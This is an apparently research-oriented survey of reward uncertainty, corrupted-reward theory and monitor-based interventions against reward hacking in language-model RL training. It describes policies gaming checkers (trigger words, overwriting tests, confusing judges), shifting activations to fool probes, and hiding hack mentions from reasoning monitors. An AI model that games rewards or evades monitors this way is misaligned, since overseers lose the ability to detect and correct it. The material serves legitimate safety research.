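Methods for mislabelled data mostly treat the errors as fixed, but a policy moves toward whatever behaviour its reward overrates. Two branches of reinforcement learning research address this problem. One estimates how uncertain a learned reward model is about each response, then lowers the reward or the weight of the update where uncertainty is high. The other studies which guarantees still hold for a learner when an adversary has altered some of its rewards.

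### Estimating how uncertain a reward is

A standard reward model outputs a single number, which doesn't show whether the model was trained on many similar examples or none. The most common remedy is to train an *ensemble* of reward models on the same preference data with different random seeds, and use the spread of their scores for a response as a measure of uncertainty. This multiplies the memory and computation needed, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes an estimate that needs less of both.

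A *Bayesian head* needs only one large model. The reward is a dot product w·φ, where φ is the model's internal representation of the response. Instead of a single weight vector w, the head uses a Gaussian distribution over w with covariance matrix Σ. The variance of the reward is then φᵀΣφ, which is large when φ points in a direction that few training examples shared.

Disagreement between human annotators is a third source of uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75 percent of comparisons. More data of the right kind resolves disagreement among the members of an ensemble but not among people, so annotator disagreement may mean that a response has no single correct reward.

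Small ensembles of reward models give very rough estimates of variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) puts the relative error of a variance computed from K models at √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71 percent for five models and 100 percent for three.

### Two responses under five rules

Suppose three reward models score response A at 8, 8 and 2, and response B at 3, 3 and 4. The trainer has to turn each set of scores into one reward.

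| Rule | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.00 | 3.33 | A |
| Median | 8.00 | 3.00 | A |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | 3.17 | 2.86 | A |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.00 | 3.22 | B |
| Minimum | 2.00 | 3.00 | B |

The first three rules are right if the third model is mistaken about A, and the last two are right if A is a hack that fooled the other two models. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which is the case.

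The variance rule also depends on the units of the reward. Dividing every score by ten divides the variances by a hundred, and the rule then ranks A higher, by 0.56 to 0.33. The other four rules give the same ranking in any units.

If the group contains only A and B, A's advantage is +1.33 under the mean and −0.5 under the minimum. Down-weighting the update could shrink the +1.33 but not make it negative.

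Hahami and colleagues show that three of these rules are versions of one formula:

r̃ = −β log[(1/K) Σ exp(−rᵢ/β)]

This is the lowest value an adversary can reach by shifting probability among the scores, where the value is the average reward plus β times the divergence from the original distribution. When β is very large, the formula gives the mean, and as β approaches zero it gives the minimum. Keeping only the first two terms of its expansion gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. This approximation can be far too low. At β = 0.5, it assigns A a reward of −2, below all three models' scores, while the full formula gives 2.55. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because the remaining terms are hard to estimate from a handful of scores.

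The same rules apply to suspicion scores. If the checker accepted a rollout and its calibrated suspicion score is s, its true reward is 1 with probability 1 − s and 0 otherwise. The mean is 1 − s, which is ordinary reward discounting. The minimum is 0 whenever there is any doubt, which is a penalty equal to the reward. Subtracting one standard deviation gives a strange result:

| Suspicion score | Mean | Mean minus the standard deviation | Full formula, β = 1 |
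|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.14 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rollout that is 80 percent likely to be a hack gets a lower reward than one that is certainly a hack, because certainty removes the uncertainty penalty. The full formula avoids this. A trainer might prefer the full formula to plain discounting because training pushes a policy toward responses whose suspicion scores are too low, so the scores of the rollouts it produces probably understate the chance that they are hacks.

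### What ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a remedy for *over-optimization*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment to label the data for much smaller reward models, and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy on ensembles of five of the smaller models.

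When the policy only chose the best of many sampled answers, the minimum and variance rules prevented over-optimization. In reinforcement learning, they only reduced it. Adding a weak penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point (a coefficient of 0.01) eliminated the rest with no visible loss in performance. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 20 times larger, which lowered performance considerably.

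Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using real human preferences. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, to compare ensembles that shared a pretrained model with ensembles that didn't. On a summarization task, picking the best of many samples beat the starting policy 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with a shared-pretraining ensemble and 90 percent with a separately pretrained one. The rule for combining the rewards mattered less than the diversity of the ensemble. Taking the mean usually worked about as well as any other rule, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

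Even the most diverse ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. In the helpfulness data, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers used a list format, but after training with an ensemble, roughly 50 percent of answers did. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward measured factual accuracy, they became shorter and dropped their numbers, since a vague summary contains little that can be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members extrapolate in the same way.

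*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what averaging reward models can achieve. It assumes that the models are drawn independently from some distribution and that the policy fully optimizes their average. As the number of models n grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would get from training on the distribution's average reward model, and the difference shrinks like 1/√n. For example, if independent errors have a standard deviation of 1 and every model also overrates some feature by 1, averaging 25 models reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to 0.2 but leaves the shared error at 1.

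The remaining error can do a lot of damage. The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(r/λ), up to a constant, where r is the response's reward and λ is the strength of the term that keeps the policy near the starting model. Overrating a response by 1 therefore multiplies its relative probability by 7.4 when λ is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

A trainer can use disagreement among several judge models to identify doubtful rollouts. This should fail when the judges share a blind spot, because if none of them detects a hack, they will all rate the rollout as clean.

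### Uncertainty weights in GRPO

Researchers have also begun to put reward uncertainty into GRPO as a weight on each advantage. SignCert-PO does this with a bound on reward errors. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead train a reward model to predict a range for each reward, and adjust the range on held-out data so that it contains the right value about 90 percent of the time. They convert its width into a noise variance σᵢ² and estimate the genuine variance in the group, σ_s², by subtracting the average noise from the observed variance. The advantage is

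Ãᵢ = [σ_s² / (σ_s² + σᵢ²)] · (rᵢ − μ)/σ_s

where μ is the ordinary group mean. The part in square brackets is close to 1 for a confident reward and close to 0 for a very uncertain one.

The paper illustrates the problem with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good short answer scores 8, and a long, heavily formatted one full of buzzwords scores 20. The mean score of the four is 9, so GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one an advantage of +1.66.

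The weight reduces the bad answer's advantage but doesn't correct the good answer's. Suppose the bad answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each. The observed variance is about 44 and the average noise variance is 25.75, so the genuine variance is 18.25. The bad answer's advantage falls from +1.66 to +0.40. But the good answer's also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because the bad answer still counts fully toward the mean and the good answer's distance from that mean is now divided by a smaller number. Leaving the bad answer out would lower the mean to 5.33 and make the good answer's advantage positive. A weighted mean would reduce the problem, as it does for other down-weighted rollouts.

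Pan and colleagues tested how well their uncertainty estimates identify reliable rewards. On the half of the responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty, their model explained 54.3 percent of the variance in helpfulness ratings on one dataset, compared with 52.7 percent for the best alternative. On a safety dataset, the figures were 98.5 and 95.5 percent. They also mention less reward hacking in the abstract, but they didn't train a policy and left that to future work. Their results support the uncertainty estimate but don't show whether the weight helps.

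### Discounting by two kinds of uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, did train agents, though not language models. An agent in a small grid world keeps five estimates of the value of each action, and three simulated annotators rate its rewards. It chooses the action with the highest value of

μ / [1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)]

where μ is the mean estimate, σ_m the spread of the five estimates and σ_h the spread of the annotators' ratings. In the experiments λ was 2, and α and β were 0.5. Reaching the goal paid 10, each step cost 0.1, and entering a trap paid 4 even though it counted against the true objective.

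On a 10×10 grid, a standard agent entered traps 4,289.5 times on average in the last 100 episodes of training. The discounting agent entered them 274 times, or 93.6 percent less often. In a separate comparison of components, the standard agent made 16.2 trap visits, an agent that estimated value and annotator uncertainty without discounting for either made 13.5, and the full method made about 0. Discounting for value uncertainty alone resulted in 4 visits, and discounting for annotator uncertainty alone resulted in 9.

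These results are weak evidence about ordinary reward hacks, because the simulated annotators disagreed more at traps by design. The third annotator's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so the typical spread across the three annotators was about 0.61 at a trap and 0.22 elsewhere. An agent that avoids disagreement therefore avoids traps, and the standard agents had no access to this signal.

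The agent may also have avoided traps by accomplishing very little. Its true return in the smallest grid settled at −4.0, exactly what an agent gets for wandering for the maximum 40 steps without reaching the goal. The table that reports this figure also lists an observed return of 9.1 and a gap of 3.2 between the observed and true returns, but they differ by 13.1. In a simulated walking task, the discounting agent's return stayed near 110, the level of a reference policy with a stable gait, while standard agents reached about 350, which Singha attributes to exploiting the simulator.

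Dividing by uncertainty has another drawback for language models: it lowers positive values but raises negative ones. A value of −2 divided by 2 becomes −1, so uncertainty makes the action look better. Dividing is harmless when a checker gives rewards of 0 or 1. But as Eisenstein and colleagues explain, preference data determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves the reward model equally accurate but greatly increases the effect of dividing by uncertainty. With a reward model, it is safer to subtract an uncertainty penalty, or to fix the zero point before dividing.

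### Favoring regions where the reward is accurate

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid scoring individual rollouts altogether. (The ICML conference site lists this work under a bolder title, with "Prevents" in place of "Mitigates".) Their method maximizes

J − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters and γ sets the strength of the second term. This favors flat regions, where small changes to the policy barely change its reward.

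The argument for flatness assumes that similar responses deserve similar rewards. If the reward model gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong, so a policy on a sharp peak of the reward is likely to be exploiting an error. The proofs apply to continuous actions with Gaussian noise. Text is discrete, so the support for using the method on language models is mostly experimental.

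In the clearest experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on grade-school mathematics problems with a small language model as the judge. The judge was given the right answer, but Qwen still learned to confuse the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The table shows accuracy on test problems after training.

| Treatment during training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
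| Judge, no regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, term that keeps the policy near its starting point | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Rule-based checker, no regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Gradient regularization undid much of the damage from the bad judge, but not all of it. The trainer takes a small trial step, recomputes the gradient on the same rollouts and uses the change to steer toward smaller gradients. This adds little computation. In one set of experiments, it raised the time per policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds.

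The gradient also grew as the policy began to hack, so its size could serve as a warning. However, Ackermann and colleagues caution that the method may favor, or even cause, hacks that lie in flat regions. Overwriting a test function might be such a hack, since many variants of it earn the full reward. They didn't observe this problem, but they didn't test that kind of task.

### When the reward itself is corrupted

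The theory of robust reinforcement learning starts from the question of what a learner can achieve if it never sees the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gave the problem a standard form. It uses a Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards, but with two reward functions. The developer cares about the true reward, while the agent sees only an observed reward, which a corruption function produces from the true one. In the extreme case, called *wireheading*, the agent takes over the channel that delivers its rewards.

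A learner can be guaranteed to do well in the worst case only if the corruption function is limited or the learner has information beyond the observed rewards. Suppose response A always earns 1 and response B always earns 0.5. Both rewards could be true, or A could deserve 0 and the corruption could raise it to 1. The learner sees the same rewards in either case, so it behaves the same way and does badly in at least one of them. Moya and colleagues' result about checkers follows the same logic.

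### Weighted regression with a corruption budget

Work on *contextual bandits* uses the second approach. In each round, the learner sees a situation, picks an action and observes a reward. In the linear version, the expected reward is the dot product of the action's known features and an unknown vector. An adversary may change the rewards, but the changes over all rounds can total at most C. The learner's *regret* is the reward it loses by not always picking the best action.

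*Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) cites a proof that an attacker can make an ordinary learner that ignores corruption choose almost any action the attacker wants in nearly all of T rounds, with total corruption that grows only logarithmically in T.

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) solves this by weighting observations. Its algorithm estimates the unknown vector by ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls estimates toward zero. Observations of familiar actions get full weight. When the uncertainty about an action exceeds a threshold, the weight falls in inverse proportion to that uncertainty, which the algorithm calculates in essentially the same way as a Bayesian head.

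A simple example with a single estimated number shows why this works. Suppose the ridge penalty is 1 and the learner tries a new kind of action whose true reward is 0. If the adversary changes the observed reward to 1, an observation with full weight moves the estimate to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. With a weight of 0.1, the estimate moves only to 0.1/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.09, so the adversary can no longer cause a large error with one well-placed change. Genuine evidence can still accumulate, since ten observations of 1 at that weight move the estimate to 0.5.

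With d features, T rounds and a known corruption budget C, the regret grows at most like d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors. The corruption adds to the regret, whereas in earlier efficient algorithms it multiplied the regret. If we ignore d and the logarithms, the additive bound for 10,000 rounds and a corruption of 50 is 150, compared with 5,000 for the multiplicative bound. The algorithm is also nearly optimal when C is unknown or zero. Ye and colleagues (2023) extended the additive bound to nonlinear reward functions and Markov decision processes.

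This is the strongest theoretical support for partial weights, but the weights serve a different purpose from those on suspicious rollouts. They affect how the learner estimates rewards, whereas gradient weighting changes how strongly a policy imitates a rollout. They also depend on how unfamiliar an action is, not on the reward it earned. The algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain actions, so it tries them more often while giving each observation less weight. That makes sense when most observations are uncorrupted, but in Singha's simulations an agent with a similar bonus went straight to the corrupted rewards.

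### Isolating a few bad labels

Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, apply a different restriction to preference data: most labels are honest, and a few may be arbitrarily wrong. An ordinary reward model gives the recorded preference a probability of σ(Δr), where Δr is the preferred response's reward minus the other's and σ is the logistic function. Their method adds a correction δᵢ to each comparison and minimizes

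−log σ(Δrᵢ + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ|

summed over comparisons. The second term makes corrections costly, so most of them stay at zero. A large correction identifies a label that the reward model can't otherwise explain.

Solving for δᵢ shows that the correction down-weights surprising labels without deleting them. In the ordinary loss, a comparison pulls on the reward difference with strength 1 − σ(Δr). The correction caps this pull at λ. With λ = 0.3, if the model gives a recorded label a probability of only 5 percent, the label's pull is reduced from 0.95 to 0.3. A label with a probability above 70 percent keeps its full pull.

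The guarantee requires the number of bad labels to grow more slowly than the dataset, so that their share approaches zero. This might be true of occasional misclicks, but not of labels from annotators who consistently prefer longer answers. The reward model would also learn this preference, so the labels wouldn't look surprising.

### Do these assumptions hold for language models?

A small corruption budget is plausible only early in training. Each run in *Steering RL Training* produced 51,200 rollouts. If a policy hacks on 79 percent of the rollouts in the second half of such a run, about 20,000 rewards are corrupt. A regret bound that includes C still holds in this case, but it allows a loss as large as the hacking itself, so it is no longer useful. Bukharin and colleagues' condition fails for similar reasons if the outliers are hacks in the policy's own rollouts.

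Uncertainty estimates for language models also lack the guarantees that the theory requires. In a linear bandit, the learner can calculate its uncertainty from the features of the actions it has tried. A reward model's uncertainty depends on how a neural network extrapolates, and the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues gave low uncertainty for the responses that training had pushed furthest from the data. Pan and colleagues' prediction ranges have a proof of coverage, but it holds only if new responses come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Training breaks this condition because it deliberately changes the policy's responses, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that large shifts may make the ranges unreliable.

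The most serious mismatch is that the errors depend on what the policy does. The bandit adversary has a fixed budget, and every corrupted reward uses up some of it. An exploitable error in a checker has no such limit, so a hack receives a false reward every time the policy produces it. This is much closer to the corruption function in the 2017 paper, which has no budget.

The weights also stop protecting the learner when a corrupted reward is repeated. In the ridge example, ten corrupted observations move the estimate as far as ten uncorrupted ones. As an action becomes familiar, its uncertainty falls and its weight rises to 1, so the corrupted reward eventually counts in full. An ensemble would have the same problem if the developer kept retraining it on the checker's verdicts. A suspicion score avoids this only if the detector has its own information about cheating and doesn't lower a rollout's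 score merely because the policy has produced many like it.

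## Will the model learn to stay where the detector is unsure?

Suspicion scores affect a policy only by changing how much reward or weight each rollout gets relative to the others. Whether training shifts hacks toward scores where the detector is unsure therefore depends on how each treatment turns a score into a reward or a weight, and on whether the policy can reproduce whatever lowers the score.

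### What a hack earns at each score

In this example, one rollout in a group of eight is a hack that the checker accepted. Four of the other seven are honest successes on an easier prompt, and all seven fail on a hard prompt. The table shows the hack's mean-centered advantage at three suspicion scores, with a cutoff of 0.8 for penalties and dropping.

| Treatment | Easier prompt, score 0.30 | Easier, 0.79 | Easier, 0.81 | Hard prompt, score 0.30 | Hard, 0.79 | Hard, 0.81 |
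|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty equal to the reward, above 0.8 | +0.38 | +0.38 | −0.50 | +0.88 | +0.88 | 0 |
| Drop above 0.8 | +0.38 | +0.38 | none | +0.88 | +0.88 | none |
| Gradient weight 1 − s, weighted baseline | +0.27 | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.64 | +0.20 | +0.18 |
| Discount the reward to 1 − s | +0.11 | −0.32 | −0.33 | +0.61 | +0.18 | +0.17 |

With a cutoff above 0.79, a hack with that score gets as much reinforcement as one that the detector scores as clean. Gradient weighting reinforces the hack at every score below 1, though slowly at high scores. Discounting leaves the 0.79 hack with a reward of 0.21, which reinforces it only if the other rollouts' rewards average less than that.

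More generally, discounting reinforces a hack whenever its score s is below 1 − m, where m is the average reward of the other rollouts on the prompt. If the policy solves a prompt 90 percent of the time, only hacks that score below 0.1 are reinforced. If it solves the prompt 5 percent of the time, any hack that scores below 0.95 is reinforced, which for almost any detector includes the whole range where the detector is unsure.

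The treatments also differ in how much a hack benefits from a lower score. With a cutoff of 0.8, a hack gets the full benefit when its score drops from 0.81 to 0.79 and no more after that, so hacks can end up anywhere below the cutoff. With discounting, each 0.1 reduction in the score adds 0.1 to the reward, until the score reaches zero. Gradient weights also rise steadily as the score falls. Graded treatments therefore favor hacks that the detector confidently rates as clean over hacks it is unsure about.

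In one run from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, scores moved this way even without any hacks. The run used a probe with a low cutoff and a fixed penalty, and the probe initially flagged about 60 percent of rollouts, all wrongly. Over 400 steps, the policy's internal activations shifted, lowering the probe's scores by about 0.2 on average, until almost no rollouts exceeded the cutoff. The shift averaged 0.62 in runs where the policy collapsed into wrong answers that a probe didn't flag. Those collapses were most common when the penalty was large and proportional to the score, which fits the argument about graded treatments, but the runs also differed in other ways.

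The shift in the first run made the probe more accurate on that run's rollouts because it removed only false flags. But a penalty pushes scores down for honest and dishonest rollouts alike, and a policy that has learned to lower its scores while behaving honestly may keep doing so if it later finds a hack.

### Selection with and without punishment

Dropping never punishes a rollout for being flagged, but it still changes which hacks survive. Suppose a group of 100 rollouts contains 25 honest successes, 50 failures, 20 hacks that the detector flags and 5 that it misses. The total advantages are:

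| Treatment of flagged hacks | 5 missed hacks | 20 flagged hacks | 25 honest successes | 50 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | +2.5 | +10.0 | +12.5 | −25.0 |
| Drop | +3.1 | none | +15.6 | −18.8 |
| Penalty equal to the reward | +3.5 | −6.0 | +17.5 | −15.0 |

Training reinforces the hacks the detector misses nearly as strongly when flagged samples are dropped as when they are penalized. This is because the missed hacks passed the checker, and when flagged samples are dropped, the update compares them only with honest successes and failures. As training continues, the detector will miss a growing share of the remaining hacks.

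A penalty adds a direct comparison between flagged and missed hacks, so the features that set missed hacks apart become more likely. Because all responses share the network's parameters, this can also teach the policy to produce missed hacks it has not yet tried, whereas dropping flagged samples can only select among the misses it already produces.

In the penalty runs with a probe, hacks that the probe would have missed from the start spread first. The policy's activations shifted away from the probe only after hacking had become the dominant behavior. Dropping rollouts prevented that shift but not the initial spread of missed hacks, so the outcome still depends on how many hacks the detector misses at the start.

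Even a perfect detector leaves samples that can reinforce hacking if its definition of a hack is narrow. When the experimenters used true labels to drop every hack, 4 of 10 runs still learned to hack. In one of these runs, failed attempts at the hack and correct solutions that also overwrote the tests eventually made up most of the samples left in the update.

### Errors that a policy can learn

A detector that misses a random 10 percent of hacks is quite different from one that misses a particular 10 percent. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on the same distinction in checkers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals, and deliberately added errors to a perfect checker. The table shows the percentage of new problems the trained models solved in one attempt.

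| Checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Accepting a random half of all wrong answers lowered performance by a few points, far less than accepting every response that contained one particular word, even though such responses were a minority at the start of training.

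The two words had different effects because the models associated them with different kinds of writing. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of otherwise sensible arithmetic. They stopped improving because the checker soon accepted everything, which left no gradient. Models rewarded for "python" began to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and forgot how to do the arithmetic.

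To predict which errors do the most harm, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a feature t as

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(yᵢ)

where the sum runs over S_t, the responses that contain the feature, and A* is the advantage that a perfect checker would give. It is positive if responses with the feature tend to be better than average. They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase that the checker would accept.

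Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one led to a plateau. For rare phrases, the error hurt training only when the conditional advantage was positive. One phrase that appeared in 5.9 percent of responses, with a conditional advantage of −0.14, faded, and the true success rate reached 0.89. Another phrase had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared in 12.8 percent of responses, and the success rate fell to 0.02. A rare phrase with a conditional advantage of +0.21 spread along with the correct answers it accompanied, and the success rate stalled at 0.72.

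A lower initial error rate can even come with worse results. When the experimenters halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, so that it covered only numbers on one side of the right answer, there were fewer errors at first. But the smaller range rewarded consistent over- or underestimation, and results got worse.

A judge model's biases follow a similar pattern. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a judge's scores and recorded when Qwen3-4B began to exploit it. The model did so in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. They also measured how strongly the favored feature was associated with good answers over the first 60 steps, using an odds ratio, where 1 means no association. Exploitation began after 478 and 460 steps in the two settings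 with the lowest ratios (0.53 and 0.57, respectively), and after 68 to 116 steps in the three with the highest (0.91 to 1.09). Six runs are not many, but the order agrees well with the arithmetic experiments.

The most dangerous hacks for a suspicion score to miss are those that resemble good work. Training on honest successes reinforces the features they share with these hacks, so the policy moves toward the hacks before it has been rewarded for any of them. An undetected hack that looks bizarre is less likely to spread.

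### Would random treatment help?

Egashira and colleagues also made their triggers unreliable. When the checker accepted "python" 80 percent of the time instead of always, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen model got worse at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, neither model exploited the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker.

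Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50 percent to the trigger's conditional advantage being too low. But conditional advantage, as defined above, doesn't depend on how often the error occurs. Comparing average rewards seems to explain the result better. A response that is always wrong but accepted with probability p gets an average reward of p, while an honest attempt gets an average reward equal to the policy's success rate. That rate started near 0.2 and could reach 0.86 or more, so honest attempts eventually get a higher average reward than a trigger that works 80 percent of the time. When the trigger works only 50 percent of the time, honest attempts overtake it much sooner, apparently before its use can spread.

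By the same reasoning, unreliability should give little protection against a trigger that doesn't hurt performance on the task. Including "Certainly" does not make the arithmetic worse, so it raises the expected reward whenever p is above zero. In those runs, lowering p improved the outcome only gradually.

A trainer could penalize doubtful rollouts at random, for example with a probability equal to the suspicion score s. An accepted rollout would earn 1 − s on average, the same as with discounting, but the reward would be noisier. Randomness also removes the abrupt change in reward at a fixed cutoff, so a rollout that scores 0.79 can still be penalized.

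In standard GRPO, random penalties have a further advantage. If two of eight rollouts are hacks with a score of 0.5 and the rest are failures, discounting both hacks to 0.5 leaves their advantages at +1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the discount. Penalizing each hack with probability 0.5 has three possible outcomes:

- With probability 1/4, both escape, and each gets +1.73.
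- With probability 1/2, one escapes and gets +2.65, while the other gets −0.38.
- With probability 1/4, neither escapes, and the group has no gradient.

The average is +1.00 per hack, so the randomness restores part of the discount, although hacking still pays on this prompt.

However, random penalties can't make a detector's blind spots random. *Steering RL Training* and its follow-up simulated detectors by flipping some of the true labels, so every hack ran the same risk of being caught. In the larger study, simulated detectors with 70 and 90 percent accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as a real probe and a real judge of equal or higher accuracy. But a trainer without the true labels can randomize only what happens after the detector assigns a score, so a hack that always scores 0.02 would escape the penalty 98 percent of the time.

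### How detectors lose accuracy during training

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that the judge's accuracy dropped by 43 percent in the first three runs with a penalty from Qwen3 235B. Three other judges, which had taken no part in the training, scored the same rollouts, and their accuracy dropped by 30 to 34 percent.

Part of such a drop can occur without the policy learning anything. Before training, Qwen3 235B detected 67 percent of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of honest rollouts. On a batch containing only the same kinds of hacks, its accuracy would be 67 percent, down from 86 percent on the mixed validation set. This change in the mix can't explain the whole loss, and it explains even less of the loss for Kimi K2.5, which detected 87 percent of hacks before training and still lost 33 percent of its accuracy. The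 hacks must also have become harder for judges in general to recognize, not just for the judge that set the penalties. A second judge held in reserve is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears.

An automated analysis of the rollouts found several surface features that were more common in hacks the judge missed. One of them appeared in 5 percent of hacks without a judge and 29 percent with one. The features' individual correlations with the judge's mistakes were mostly well below 0.1 in absolute value, so no single feature explains the loss.

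Accuracy before training did little to predict which judges would stay accurate during it. Four judges performed similarly on the validation set, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy in training and allowed less hacking. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

Retraining the detector can slow the loss. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a judge with a learnable error caused 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems to collapse. After the experimenters fine-tuned judges on known errors, none of the eight collapses seen across two datasets recurred. But a new search found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time.

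### More signal, more evasion

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (ICML 2026) finds that detectors that leak more learning signal suppress hacking better, but the model also evades them more often. A penalty proportional to the score leaks the most, because every difference in score becomes a difference in reward. A fixed penalty reveals only whether a rollout's score crossed the cutoff. Dropping flagged rollouts leaks the least, because it removes them from the comparison.

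In these experiments, a stronger detector signal clearly reduced hacking but contributed little to evasion compared with other influences. Going by the correlations given earlier, the detector's share of the reward accounts for about 42 percent of the variation in hacking between setups, but only about 6 percent of the variation in how far probe scores shifted. Both figures come from one programming task and one small model, and judge penalties varied too little to test their relationship with evasion.

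Suppression and evasion can occur together, as they did with the probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs. That probe kept hacking suppressed both in repeats of those runs and in seven new runs with the training problems in a different order. The policy's activations did not shift in the repeats, but in the new runs the probe's scores fell by 0.32 on average, at least as much as with the ordinary probe that had failed. A developer who looked only at the hacking rate would have concluded that the new runs had gone as well as the repeats, even though the probe was losing its value for later use.

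### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a detector can read it. Applying a penalty to the reasoning can make it less reliable as evidence without stopping the hacks. Google reported such a case in October 2026, after a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's reasoning during training. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case to illustrate why the company avoids penalizing model reasoning.

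Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives measurements from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, while words related to hacking became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

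If the 26 percent increase reflects the number of hacks, then unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while mentioned hacks fell by only a tenth. The penalty therefore changed the model's writing far more than its behavior. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, although the effect appeared in only one small run.

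Dropping rollouts because of their reasoning would avoid punishing that reasoning directly, but it would still select for hacks that the model doesn't admit to. If a detector relied on the model's admissions and the trainer dropped every hack it found, the only hacks left in the update would be the 11.2 percent that the model didn't mention at the start, all at full weight.

### Where imperfect detectors held

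Policies often fail to find errors they could exploit. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models could earn their reward by solving an arithmetic puzzle or by tampering with the files that defined and tested it. Although there was no detector, only two of eight models learned to tamper, and the others got better at the puzzles.

Khalifa and colleagues next fine-tuned the other six models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2 percent of which contained hacks. They then repeated the reinforcement learning. Two of the six models now hacked on 80 to 90 percent of rollouts at their peak, while Llama-3.1-8B still hardly hacked. A model may similarly leave a detector's blind spot unused for a long time, until another stage of training supplies the first examples of exploiting it.

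Egashira and colleagues found that the error that had ruined the other models had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, because it never wrote "python" during training. Errors that depended on response length were also hard to exploit. In most of those runs, the checker's rate of wrong acceptances stayed below 30 percent and learning was only slower. In two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset that Wang and colleagues tested, the model did not exploit the bias, probably because it rarely produced the favored feature there. It did exploit the same two biases on the other dataset. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the share of wrong acceptances from weak programming tests also did not grow.

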